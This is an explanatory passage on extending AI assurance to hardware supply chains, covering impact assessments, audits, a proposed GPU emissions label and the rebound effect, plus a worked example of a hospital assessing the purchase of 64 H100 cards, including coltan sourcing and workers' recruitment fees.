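Organisations that build or buy AI increasingly pay for "assurance", meaning checks that a system is lawful, fair and reliable. Thomas and colleagues want these checks to cover hardware, using four methods from other industries: impact assessments before a project starts, reporting and audits afterwards, sustainable investing, and certification by an outside body. They chose these methods because companies already use them on supply chains, but found most of them immature or badly applied to AI's upstream harms.

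Impact assessment looks the most promising because it happens while a buyer can still choose something else. However, existing methods don't fit the purchase of a rack of servers, because human rights assessments suit projects with an obvious physical site, such as a dam, and those for AI cover what the algorithm does.

The other three methods still have their old weaknesses. Supplier audits miss coerced labour, and certified smelters have allegedly processed coltan from Rubaya. The economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen calculated that when investors shun companies they disapprove of, those companies' cost of capital rises by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Thomas and colleagues accept that industry-run methods are not enough on their own. An "ethical AI" certificate based on these audits could even do harm by reassuring buyers who would otherwise have asked questions.

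#### A label for emissions

Arnez-Jordan and colleagues want the standard traffic-light emissions label from their 2025 workshop to be compulsory, because companies that volunteer carbon figures choose what to count and which accounting rules to use.

A common method for estimating emissions would be useful even without the colours. Estimates of the emissions from making an H100 range from 164 to 225 kilograms, so if the line between green and amber fell at 200, the card's colour would depend on which estimate was used. The label would also need to state whether it rates a card's total emissions or its emissions per calculation. If it rated emissions per calculation, a newer card could earn a green label by working faster while the industry's emissions grew. This is the rebound effect, a concern raised at the workshop.

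Labels work best when shoppers can compare two similar products and care about the difference. Few members of the public choose a GPU, and the few companies that buy most of them can demand better data than a label provides. Labels make more sense for phones and laptops.

#### Reporting, purchasing and longer use

Developers could report the card hours each model used, the cards' expected life and how busy they were, so that outsiders could estimate the embodied impact. Publishing these figures may also change behaviour. A study by Benedikt Downar and colleagues found that after Britain required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions in 2013, those companies' emissions fell by about 8 percent compared with those of similar European companies. But those emissions came from the companies' own operations, which they controlled. Model developers have similar control over their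 card hours, but not over a smelter's pollution.

Purchasing standards reach suppliers more directly. A large buyer can require a server maker to name its assembly plants, repay workers' recruitment fees and give workers a safe way to complain. The buyer has to be willing to help correct problems before dropping a supplier, or factories will have a reason to hide abuses.

Keeping hardware longer doesn't depend on any supplier's honesty. But it doesn't reduce metal use or waste if the operator still buys just as many new cards, as a fast-growing AI company might.

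### What an AI impact assessment could record

A useful entry would help someone make a decision. Suppose a hospital plans to buy 64 H100 cards to read scans. The assessment could record:

- **Quantity and life.** The hospital needs 64 cards, expects to keep them for six years and has a contract for their disposal. Keeping them for six years instead of four cuts the hardware used up each year by a third.
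- **Embodied impact, as a range.** Making the cards emits about 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide by NVIDIA's figure. Including the rest of the servers could bring the total to nearly 50 tonnes.
- **Named sites.** The supplier has identified the factory that assembles the servers but not the one that makes the memory.
- **Allegations and replies.** The smelter list includes companies that Global Witness accuses of buying smuggled coltan. They deny it and have passed their audits. The origin of the tantalum is unknown.
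- **Alternatives.** Engineers tested whether 40 cards would be enough and found that scans would take too long at busy times.
- **Action.** The assembler can't show who paid its migrant workers' recruitment fees. The hospital's purchasing manager will make repayment a condition of the contract and check with the workers' representatives after six months.

The entry should record "unknown" where nobody knows, since "no issues found" could describe either a clean smelter or one that nobody has investigated. It should also put the strongest demand where the hospital has the most influence. Buying sixty-four cards gives the hospital no power over Rubaya, but a group of hospitals that buy servers together might persuade an assembler to repay its workers.
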